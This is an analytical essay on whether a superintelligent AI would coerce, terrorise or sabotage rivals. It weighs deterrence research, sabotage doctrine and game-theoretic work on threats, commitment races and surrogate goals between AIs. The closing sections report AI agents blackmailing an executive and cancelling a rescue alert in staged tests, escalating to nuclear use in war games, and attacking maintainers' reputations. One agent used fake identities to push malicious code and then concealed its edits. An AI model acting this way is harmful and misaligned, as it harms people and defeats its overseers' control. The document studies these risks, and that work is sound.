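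In the early studies, the chance of conviction is the number of convictions divided by the number of recorded offences, so a state that records too many offences will seem to have both more crime and a lower chance of conviction. States with a lot of crime may also convict a smaller share of offenders because their courts are overloaded. Both problems make certainty of conviction look like a stronger deterrent than it is.

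If the general finding is right, raising a penalty from 500 to 5,000 would deter fewer people than the multiplication suggests. Many offenders act on impulse, expect to get away with it, or do not know what the penalty is. The staff of an AI laboratory would have months to think about the danger, so they might respond more strongly to a severe penalty than a burglar does. The research also compares fines and prison terms, which are far milder than the punishments in the argument for terror. A risk of endless pain might deter someone who is not deterred by five more years in prison. Even so, the finding is a reason not to rely on tiny probabilities, because people who ignore a small chance of prison may also ignore a small chance of something worse.

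#### Shelling in Chechnya

Most research on civil wars suggests that attacks on civilians help insurgents recruit. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, found evidence for the opposite in Chechnya, where Russian forces were fighting separatist and Islamist rebels. He studied 159 artillery strikes on populated places between June 2000 and December 2005, which killed at least 265 people. One base fired at random times as a matter of doctrine, to make it harder for rebels to move around. Most of the fire from another base resulted from accidents or drunkenness. Neither pattern depended much on how rebellious a village was, so the shelling was unusually similar to a random experiment.

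Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar one that Russian guns had not hit, and counted rebel attacks in both during the 90 days before and after the strike. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages, but only from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The drop was therefore 0.51 attacks larger in the shelled villages, a reduction of about 24 per cent. He also checked whether the rebels had moved to neighbouring villages, and found no significant difference between the neighbours of shelled villages and those of the others.

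Lyall's study is the best evidence here that terror can suppress resistance, at least for a while, but it is much weaker evidence that more suffering suppresses it better. Strikes that killed or wounded people had a clearer effect than strikes that did not. The number of casualties made no clear difference, although Lyall warned that he had too few cases to be sure. The villagers also could not avoid the next barrage by behaving well. Shelling may have worked by disrupting the rebels' supplies, or by turning villagers against rebels who could not protect them, rather than by giving anyone a reliable reason to comply.

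Later research questioned the 90-day limit. *Random or Retributive?* (2016) used interviews and other ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages between 2001 and 2005, and distinguished random violence from violence that punished a particular village. Rebels responded to random violence in the same area, but at least six months later. They responded to punishment at least nine months later and in other areas, because avengers did not want to bring more punishment on their own villages. Lyall's method would have missed both responses. However, ethnographic evidence can establish that people took revenge without establishing how many attacks there would have been otherwise, so we can't use it to determine whether the revenge outweighed the earlier fall in attacks.

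The timing matters for a superintelligence. A government fighting a long insurgency has to worry about revenge nine months later. An AI might not, if it only needed its rivals to hesitate for three months while it gained a decisive lead. Terror could therefore look useful to such an AI, even though the same result makes it look short-sighted for the Russian army.

#### Moderate and extreme repression

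A newer study suggests that the amount of violence matters after all. *Repression Works (Just Not in Moderation)* combines detailed data from Chechnya with an analysis of conflicts within 71 countries. It finds that government violence increases opposition at low and moderate levels but reduces it at extreme ones. Above some threshold, which varies by place, the opposition can no longer recruit, and the rebellion collapses even if the government keeps killing innocent people.

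This finding better supports the terror argument. A superintelligence could presumably reach levels of violence that most governments cannot, and it might know where the threshold was. The study also implies that a limited campaign of terror could be the worst option, since the AI would make enemies without frightening enough of them. But mass killing and displacement can make a rebellion collapse by leaving it without recruits, and neither requires keeping anyone alive to suffer. The finding therefore supports using overwhelming force more directly than it supports torment.

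#### Torture in Guatemala

The most relevant study of torture itself is Sullivan's (2014) *The (in)effectiveness of torture for combating insurgency*, which covers the Guatemalan civil war. Sullivan used monthly data on political violence in each municipality from 1977 to 1994, drawn from 22 press and human rights sources and thousands of interviews. He compared places where government forces had tortured people with similar places where they had not, and measured the short-term change in killings. Torture had no robust relationship with later killings by insurgents, but killings by government forces rose significantly.

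In a summary of the study, Sullivan (2014) suggested that the insurgents had reorganised in response to the torture or used it to win popular support. The soldiers were highly skilled and had almost no fear of punishment, so incompetence and legal restraint are unlikely to explain the result. The study found no robust relationship, but there could still be a small one. The torture also may not have caused the rise in government killings. One reader of the summary suggested that an army that stops restraining itself may torture and kill more at the same time.

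Sullivan also reports that observers accused about 80 per cent of states of torture in any given year between 1981 and 2010. This is little evidence that torture deters anyone, though some people argue that governments would have stopped if it didn't work. Governments also torture people to get confessions, to punish them or because nobody stops the interrogators, so they might continue even if it deterred nobody.

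#### How far the findings carry over

An AI's human rivals would share the feelings and loyalties of the people in these studies. Some would want revenge, and others would give in to protect their families. If the rivals were small groups of engineers, though, they could resign, and they might be easier to frighten than insurgents, who have already accepted a high risk of death. Soldiers guarding a state's AI project would be more like the fighters in Chechnya and Guatemala.

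The AI would also know more than any army. Armies often punish whole villages because they cannot find out who is helping the enemy. An AI with access to phones, cameras and messages could punish the wrong people far less often, which would give individuals a much better reason to comply. This is a reason to expect an AI's threats to work better than a government's. But an AI that knew exactly who its rivals were could also remove them, so whether its threats work better than removal would matter more than whether they work better than an army's.

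None of the findings applies directly when the rival is another AI. It might feel no fear and have no family to protect. Whether a threat worked on it would depend on its goals and how it made decisions.

### Sabotage as an alternative

The most detailed published strategy for stopping rival AI projects relies on breaking machines rather than hurting people. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country complete dominance or that might escape its makers' control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They are writing about rival governments, not a superintelligence facing weaker opponents, but an AI with a large lead would find most methods of sabotage easier.

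Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious steps. Spies first find out what a project is doing. Hackers or insiders then secretly damage its training data or its model, so that the finished system performs badly. If that fails, a state can openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and after that it can bomb the building, though they think bombing would probably be unnecessary. The most serious step is to threaten things unrelated to AI.

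Threats of sabotage are easier to believe than threats of punishment, because punishing a rival who has already succeeded only adds to the AI's losses. Suppose the strong AI in the example can wreck a competing project before it is finished, and loses 3 by doing so. It would lose 20 by doing nothing, so it has an immediate reason to act, and its rivals can work this out without inspecting its code or trusting its reputation.

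The disadvantage of sabotage is that it deters rivals only if it is reliable. Suppose a competing AI would be worth 14 to the rival and the attempt uses resources worth 4, which gives the same net gain of 10 as before. If sabotage works with probability *s*, the rival can expect 14(1 − *s*) − 4, which is negative only when *s* is above about 71 per cent. By comparison, a penalty of 5,000 deters a rival who has a 1 per cent chance of being caught. An AI that could rarely find its rivals would therefore find terror more useful than sabotage. But sabotage can be useful without deterring anyone, because each success protects the AI even from a rival who was never afraid.

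Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is currently easy. They say a single unknown flaw in an office messaging program or a phone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. No defence can reliably protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long. These points depend on rivals needing enormous, visible facilities. If engineers learned to train powerful systems on a few ordinary chips, a project could hide much more easily, and the saboteur would have to rely instead on inspections or on watching the engineers.

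The gradual steps also preserve Stigler's marginal deterrence. A government whose training run has mysteriously failed still has its data centre, and can keep it by stopping. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each step means, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities to protect the public. Someone who wants a rival to stop has good reasons to make stopping safe, and a threat to torment everyone involved makes it unsafe.

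Sabotage leaves the engineers alive, with the knowledge they need to start again. The strong AI loses 3 with each attack, so after seven attacks it would have lost more than it would have lost to the competing system. If a rival were determined enough to keep rebuilding, the strong AI might therefore be tempted to kill or threaten the engineers, unless its loss from each attack had become much smaller.

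An attacker may also use coercion to carry out the sabotage itself, by blackmailing insiders into damaging a project. A threat against an insider differs from one against unknown rivals because the AI knows who the person is and can quickly see whether they have obeyed, so its chance of catching a refusal is close to 100 per cent. If obeying would leave the insider 10 units worse off, any credible penalty slightly worse than that is enough, and the AI gains nothing by threatening a fate worse than death.

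## Threats between AI systems, and whether they would be carried out

A superintelligence with a large lead has little use for threats because it can often remove weak rivals, but it cannot remove an equal. Suppose two superintelligences of similar power are in a standoff. One, the defender, protects a human population, and the other, the threatener, wants only resources. The threatener might try to get some of the defender's resources by threatening to make people suffer.

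### Why caring about people creates a target

If an AI wants only resources, an opponent has to destroy some of them to hurt it, and the AI will guard them closely. If an AI cares about people, an opponent can also hurt it by making them suffer. The opponent might capture some of the people the AI protects, or create simulated victims on its own computers, as in Sotala and Gloor's example of blackmail. Newly created victims would be useful only against an AI that cared about strangers, so an AI with compassion for everyone would be easier to threaten than one that cared only about its own citizens.

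Some s-risk researchers expect threats like this to cause more harm than sadism, because few agents want others to suffer for its own sake but almost any agent could gain from coercion. But unlike a sadist, a threatener needs to hurt people only when its threat fails. Suppose 1 per cent of powerful AIs are sadistic and 50 per cent make threats. If one threatener in ten carries out its threat, 5 per cent of AIs hurt people this way, five times the number of sadists. If only one in a hundred does, the figure is 0.5 per cent, half the number of sadists. The researchers' expectation therefore depends on threats between AIs failing fairly often.

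### How a threat can fail

Suppose the threatener demands resources that each AI values at 40. The defender would count the threatened suffering as a loss of 100, and the threatener would lose 5 by inflicting it. If the defender refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, both end up worse off than if they had settled on a transfer of even 1 unit. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda for preventing such outcomes, drawing on game theory and international relations.

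In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked a similar question about war. Wars destroy things both sides could have shared, so why don't governments agree on the result they expect and skip the fighting? He thought rational governments might still fight because they had private information, could not trust each other to keep an agreement, or wanted something they could not divide.

A threatener that does not know how stubborn the defender is may choose to risk having to carry out its threat. Suppose it sees a 90 per cent chance that the defender will give up the 40 units, and has bound itself to carry out the threat otherwise, at a loss of 5 units. Its expected gain is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 5 = 35.5. If it demanded only 20, the chance of refusal might fall to 1 per cent, but its expected gain would fall to 19.75. It therefore makes the larger demand and accepts a one in ten chance of having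 to hurt people. The defender could announce that it will refuse, but a defender that was going to yield would have the same reason to announce this.

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that information failures are especially likely between AIs and humans, because people struggle to measure an AI's capabilities or interpret its workings, and because the two sides analyse information differently. Two superintelligences might understand each other better, but each would also be better at hiding things.

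A shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know everything and can divide what they want. Clifton's agenda covers this case. A clarification on the version posted online for the Effective Altruism Foundation explains that a state expecting to lose power may prefer to fight while it is still strong. Suppose the two AIs are dividing 100 units. Each would lose 10 in a war and has a 50 per cent chance of winning everything, so each can expect 40 from fighting now. Next year, new factories will raise the defender's chance of winning to 80 per cent. It will then expect 70 from a war and accept nothing less, leaving at most 30 for the threatener. The defender could promise to leave it 45, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise. The threatener therefore does better by attacking, or by using its hostages, now.

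If the AIs wanted something they could not divide, they could draw lots for it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who, instead of fighting over a territory, could hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting it equals its chance of winning the war. The loser would have to accept the result, so this solution also requires a promise that both sides can rely on.

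### Commitment races

An AI that could bind itself to keep promises could avoid some of these conflicts, but it could also bind itself to a demand. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

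In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. If both throw away their wheels at once, they crash. AIs bargaining over resources would have a similar reason to commit themselves early, before they had thought carefully. "Early" here means before learning much about each other, however much time has passed. Learning more can weaken an AI's position, because it may discover a commitment by its opponent that it then has to yield to.

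In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before either finds out.

This can happen even if the AIs aren't greedy. Kokotajlo describes two AIs that modify themselves to punish bullies, meet many years later, and find that they define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

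Suppose the two AIs are dividing 100 units, and the first has no use for more than 50. The first AI's rule picks the split with the largest product, which is 50 × 50 = 2,500, so it thinks it deserves 50. The second AI's rule gives each of them the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Those maximums are 50 for the first and 100 for the second, so each gets two-thirds of its maximum, or about 33 for the first and 67 for the second. Their demands add up to about 117, so each thinks the other is a bully, and both have bound themselves to punish bullies severely.

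Such disasters are fairly rare among humans, but Kokotajlo thinks that AIs could make devastating commitments more easily by changing their code, and that some might have less reason to fear retaliation. He does not claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he isn't certain the problem is big.

The online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) was more optimistic at first. It argued that an AI could avoid being influenced by its opponent's commitments by not simulating the opponent until it had made its own commitments. Within days the author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the scheme might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster. A compulsory delay before commitments became binding could also help, because the AIs could withdraw demands that turned out to be incompatible. But each might then race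 to influence what the other would do when the delay ended.

### Whether superintelligences would settle instead

Two superintelligences would have strong reasons to avoid fighting, and better ways to avoid it than human governments have. They might be able to read each other's code. For example, a program playing the prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if the other player's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another.

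If AIs could read each other's code, they would have less private information and could see whether an opponent had bound itself to keep a promise. To rely on what it read, each AI would need to know that its opponent was actually running that code and was not hiding other systems.

Even if AI systems could verify each other's commitments perfectly, that would not settle which deal to make. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their users. One slot is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, and another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. If the assistants choose different slots, both users get nothing. Each assistant may expect the other to run a program that demands the slot its own user prefers but yields to any program that always insists on its demand. The best response is to always insist. If both assistants do this,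 the meeting never happens, even though each could read the other's code.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* suggests that agents could make incompatible demands no matter how capable they are, because they might start from different assumptions or reason differently when they lack time to consider everything.

Another way to avoid threats is never to give in to them, which is LessWrong's advice about the basilisk. In the example where the threatener demands 40 and loses 5 by following through, making the threat is profitable unless the threatener expects a refusal more than eight times in nine. An AI that responded to incentives would therefore not threaten a defender that always refused and could prove it. If the defender would also retaliate by destroying factories worth 60 to the threatener, the threat would be unprofitable if the threatener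 expected a refusal more than about 38 per cent of the time.

The policy fails if the threatener commits itself first. Suppose it has already bound itself to threaten everyone and punish every refusal, whatever it learns about its targets. The defender now loses 100 by refusing and 40 by giving in, so it has a reason to give in. A defender that had already bound itself to refuse would still refuse, but if both had bound themselves, the threatener would carry out its threat and people would suffer.

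To ignore threats, an AI also needs a definition of a threat. An AI that uses the Nash solution may treat an opponent's honest request for 67 units as extortion. Even if it followed Yudkowsky's rule of sometimes accepting unfair offers, slightly more than a quarter of such negotiations would fail. Refusing threats is safest when both AIs can verify that policy before either commits itself, and when they roughly agree on what counts as extortion.

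### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal would reduce the harm when a threat fails, without requiring the AIs to agree on who should yield. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who studies cooperation between AI systems, proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named it a year later.

Suppose the defender's designers make it care about something harmless, such as whether anyone builds a platinum sphere of one exact size. The defender counts this as a loss of 100, the same as the threatened suffering. If building the sphere is also a loss of 5 for the threatener, it can threaten to do that instead. The defender still gives in 90 per cent of the time. When it refuses, the threatener builds the sphere rather than inflicting suffering.

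| Expected result | Threat against people | Threat to build the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's gain | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Resources the defender loses | 36 | 36 |
| Real harm, as the defender's designers count it | 10 | 0 |

Surrogate goals make extortion less dangerous, but the defender still loses its resources nine times in ten. The threatener's prospects do not change, so it has no reason to resist the arrangement.

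The threatener must believe that the defender truly cares about the sphere. The threatener has good reason to doubt this, because any defender would prefer its enemies to threaten something worthless. The defender might have to let the threatener inspect its goals, or show that it adopted this surrogate goal long before the dispute.

The defender must also remain as willing to give in as before. If it secretly reasons that a sphere hurts nobody and gives in only half the time, the threatener's expected gain falls to 17.5, and the threatener will go back to threatening people. If the defender becomes more willing to give in, it loses more resources.

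Finally, the threatener must not benefit from real suffering. Suppose it is mildly sadistic and would gain 10 from hurting people, so that following through leaves it 5 better off instead of 5 worse off. Its expected gain from threatening people is then 36.5. The defender could still make the sphere a more attractive target by giving in to threats against it slightly over 92 per cent of the time. But a serious sadist would hurt people even if the defender gave in, and no surrogate goal could prevent that.

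When the sphere and the people count equally, the threatener has no reason to prefer the sphere as a target. Designers could make the AI care slightly more about the sphere. But if the AI counted its loss as 101 instead of 100, it would expect to lose 10.1 instead of 10, which would give it a slight reason to delete the surrogate goal. Yudkowsky's proposal about meaningless pieces of paper had a similar weakness. Designers could instead make the AI slightly less willing to give in to threats against people, but this could lead to more harm if an incompetent threatener ignored the sphere.

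#### Tests on language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) ran the first experiments with surrogate goals in language models, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the other version of that scenario, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The model advising the owner should be equally likely to give in to either threat.

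The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt and ask the model to adopt one. Another was to fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. The researchers also tried a three-step method in which the model checks whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and responds to the rewritten version in a new conversation that does not mention surrogate goals. The new conversation leaves out the fact that the original threat was harmless, because that information might make the model less willing to give in. In a variant, the researchers fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

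Fine-tuning made the models' responses to the two kinds of threat most similar. The three-step method was almost as good, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers used 1,216 other scenarios to check whether the models started trying to prevent money from burning when nobody had made a threat. The three-step method changed behaviour by about 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning by about 9. The researchers favoured the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects.

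These results show that a model can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. But the idea also requires an opponent to believe this and change its target, which the researchers did not test. The models could only give in or refuse. The researchers had to adjust their prompts because some models never gave in, while others gave in to pointless threats. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the side effects could be quite different in current ones. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many of the threats that the researchers had results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

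### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the concept with an example in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each country leaves the decision to a commission of experts, which can demand the desert or yield it. If both commissions send troops to demand it, the countries fight a devastating war.

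The countries do not know what their commissions will do, but they can change the instructions. Each tells its commission not to raise an army if the other country does the same. A commission can still demand the desert by sending the country's leader, and both commissions must treat it as being as bad as war if both leaders claim the desert. The commissions' problem has the same structure as before, so if they would have gone to war, they both send their leaders and nobody dies, and if one would have yielded, it still yields.

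More formally, a new game is a safe Pareto improvement on the original if every original player is certain to get at least as much as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this holds exactly when one can match the outcomes of the two games so that each new outcome is at least as good for everyone as the one it replaces. To find such matches, they assume that the representatives never choose an option when another is better whatever the opponent does, and always play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption would fail if a commission could not take a harmless conflict as seriously as a war.

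DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether AIs would choose such an arrangement for themselves. In their model, each AI submits a program that first works out what would happen if both sides bargained as usual. If the result would be wasteful, and both programs propose the same improvement, they switch to it. For example, the assistants who failed to arrange a meeting could agree in advance to use slot 3 whenever they chose different slots.

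The paper's main result is that, under certain assumptions, each AI does at least as well by its own estimate if it is willing to renegotiate up to a certain point. At that point, each side gets the least it could get from any efficient deal, meaning one where neither side could do better without making the other worse off. In the example of the threat, the defender's worst efficient deal is to give up the 40 units, so renegotiating to that point would limit its loss to 40, instead of the 100 it would lose if the threatener followed through.

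The assumptions are strong. The AIs must submit their programs independently, be able to read each other's code precisely, and expect no punishment for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni's research agenda lists these assumptions as problems to study, and reports unpublished work in which the core argument did not seem to need independent commitments.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments to the idea. In its version of Chicken, a crash gives each player −9, or −18 in total, while every other outcome totals 6. The players agree to choose "dare" or "swerve" only on paper. Whatever they choose, they carry out one of the outcomes without a crash, then make payments so that each ends up with what their choices would have earned. If both write "dare", they have 24 left over, the difference between 6 and −18,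 and they pay it to an outsider who bought the right to it beforehand.

If each player dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so this right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The players share the price and never crash. This matters for people caught between two AIs because the AIs would lose money where they would otherwise have caused a catastrophe. It works only if both AIs can pay and trust whatever enforces the payments.

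Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several schemes on randomly generated games, 50,000 of each size. Allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements available much more often, but also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which one to use. They can therefore reproduce the problem they are meant to solve if each AI insists on the safe Pareto improvement that benefits it most.

### Whether AIs would adopt them

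According to the agenda, AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help from anyone today, but this is not certain enough to rely on. One difficulty is that an AI that expects a conflict to be harmless may demand more, just as people with insurance may take more risks. Its opponent then has less reason to take part. DiGiovanni suggests that an AI might have to show that it would have made the same demands if the opponent had refused to take part. A stricter condition is that it would have made the same demands even if it had known about the refusal before choosing them.

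The timing of a surrogate goal could matter for the same reason. An AI that adopts the goal before deciding what to demand still has something to lose from threats when it makes that decision. If it sets its demands first and then makes its successor care about a harmless object, it may choose more aggressive demands because it expects to avoid the consequences.

Developers could also accidentally prevent their AIs from using surrogate goals. For example, they might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against losing control of it. But if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans. Such an exception would need careful testing, because an AI could use it as a pretext for other changes to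 its values.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend rash commitments or overlook safe alternatives. Its researchers' informal impression is that models in 2026 mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even when given a lot of background material. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how the tests might work and what would count as a clear mistake.

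## What present AI systems do to people who stand in their way

Nobody can observe how a superintelligence treats its rivals, but people sometimes get in the way of existing AI agents. Some language models already work as agents, pursuing a task over many steps by sending emails, running code or browsing the web. Researchers have staged conflicts between agents and people to see what the agents do. In 2026, a few conflicts also involved real people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

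### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) describes the best-known staged conflict. It gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company, along with a goal such as strengthening American industry. The model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal. No instruction mentioned blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79.

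The models made these threats to stay in operation. In a control version, where nobody planned to replace the model and its goal matched the company's, none of the models blackmailed anyone. A model that wanted to humiliate people as an end in itself would have had a reason to do so there too.

A more extreme version tested whether models would let the executive die. He was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. More than half of the models were willing to cancel it, which is closer to removing a rival than to tormenting one.

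The scenario was contrived. The emails put the affair, the replacement and the deadline close together, and Anthropic acknowledged that this may have made blackmail look like the obvious next step. A model working with a real inbox would see thousands of irrelevant messages and have more ways to object to being replaced. The experiment shows that models would blackmail someone when they had a strong reason and an easy opportunity, but it doesn't show how often they would have both in real use.

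The models might also have been playing along with what they took for a story. To check this, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded it was a test. This is evidence against the idea that models misbehave only when they think a situation is fictional. It also suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is. But the comparison isn't a proper experiment, because the model sorted the runs itself, and the beliefs it stated may not have determined its choice.

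Newer models do much better on this test. Anthropic reported in 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had completed it without blackmailing anyone. Better training probably explains much of the change. But the scenario has been public since 2025, and a newer model may recognise it, so a perfect score is weaker evidence of how it would behave in unfamiliar situations.

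### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

In Anthropic's experiment, the executive had no chance to threaten the model in return. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied both sides of a confrontation by having Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. On each turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

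| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

In a war game, Gemini deliberately started an all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 also reached all-out nuclear war twice, but only because the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate accidents.

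The models threatened each other constantly and rarely backed down. Payne counted 268 nuclear threats and attacks after which he could observe the opponent's response. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of them, and after only 18 per cent of those at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike. Eight of the 30 available actions involved some concession, but no model chose one, even when losing. If rival AIs behaved like this, threatening them would usually be a bad strategy.

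In the few cases where deterrence worked, the side making the threat had already shown that it would carry out its threats. This fits the strategic argument that an AI might hurt someone early to make its later threats believable. Claude also went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its middle-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones, so opponents who took its announcements literally underestimated the danger.

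Payne also concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict instead of preventing it. Two copies of Claude playing each other found each other highly credible, but they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible, but their game lasted 40 turns. With only one such game per model, the gap could easily come from other differences between the models.

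The game's design encouraged stubbornness. In some scenarios, a leader who backed down risked losing allies, and in others the game ended at a fixed time, after which a losing side could not recover. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities. Gemini said it deliberately used its reputation for unpredictability, but the briefing had already described one side's leader as unpredictable. No people played the game, so we do not know how many would have made concessions, but Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China.

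GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but it used them in every game with one. A safety tester who ran only open-ended games would have thought the model much more peaceful than it was.

The game cannot show whether a model would hurt people when it had nothing to gain, because nuclear strikes were a way to win. GPT-5.2 described one of its largest attacks as "strictly limited to military targets". In a real war, millions of people would suffer from such a strategy whether or not the attacker wanted them to.

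### An attack on a volunteer's reputation

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free program for drawing graphs that is downloaded about 130 million times a month, as a volunteer. In February 2026, he rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved. The agent then published an article attacking his character, as he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). According to Willison (2026), a programmer's blog about AI, the agent replied to the rejection with a link to the article, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

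Shambaugh thinks the agent was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The agent did not get its code accepted, but the article persuaded some readers. In a later post, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

People disagree about how much a human had to do with the article. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give a model a personality and leave it to act on its own. Activity data published on The Shamblog show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and posted the article eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software did most of the work. But a person can send an instruction in a few seconds, so the data do not rule out that somebody told the agent to retaliate. Some of Shambaugh's readers thought this much more likely than an agent deciding to retaliate by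 itself.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he said he had neither asked for the article nor read it before it appeared, and that he gave the agent very little day-to-day guidance. Shambaugh believes him, but the operator had an obvious reason to play down his role, and he left the agent running for six days after the article appeared.

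Even if the operator's account is true, he had shaped the agent's behaviour. The personality file he published described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down or let humans bully it. The file contained no instruction to smear anyone, and its only real rule was not to be an "asshole". But given these instructions, a model could easily treat an ordinary rejection as an attack. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so outsiders cannot tell which model wrote the article.

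This case is the closest to revenge, because the agent attacked someone who had already refused it. But the attack also had a practical purpose, since maintainers can change their minds. The agent later apologised and kept offering code to other projects, which suggests it had no lasting aim of hurting Shambaugh.

404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a similar dispute, in which an agent wrote several blog posts complaining about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it. A kill switch stopped the agent once but failed the next time. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the editor whom the agent had accused found evidence that its operator had changed the code between the two attempts. An agent that keeps going after people try to stop it may therefore be doing so partly because of its operator.

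### Fake identities in a security test

In July 2026, agents targeted real people without any instruction to deceive them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models solved hacking challenges on simulated networks. It had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

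In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project as a possible way to solve the challenge. The project's maintainers had to approve any change, so the agent researched them and used several fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test, but it said the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

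The humans running the test made the behaviour easier by not telling the agents to leave real people alone and, in some runs, by giving the agent a faulty prompt that led it to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. This explains only part of the behaviour, because in other runs an agent did the same thing even though it had everything it needed to succeed.

It is also uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people, according to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes. Its attempts to conceal its actions show that it expected somebody to object, but a model could do the same in an exercise it thought was simulated. The maintainer faced the same pressure whatever the model believed.

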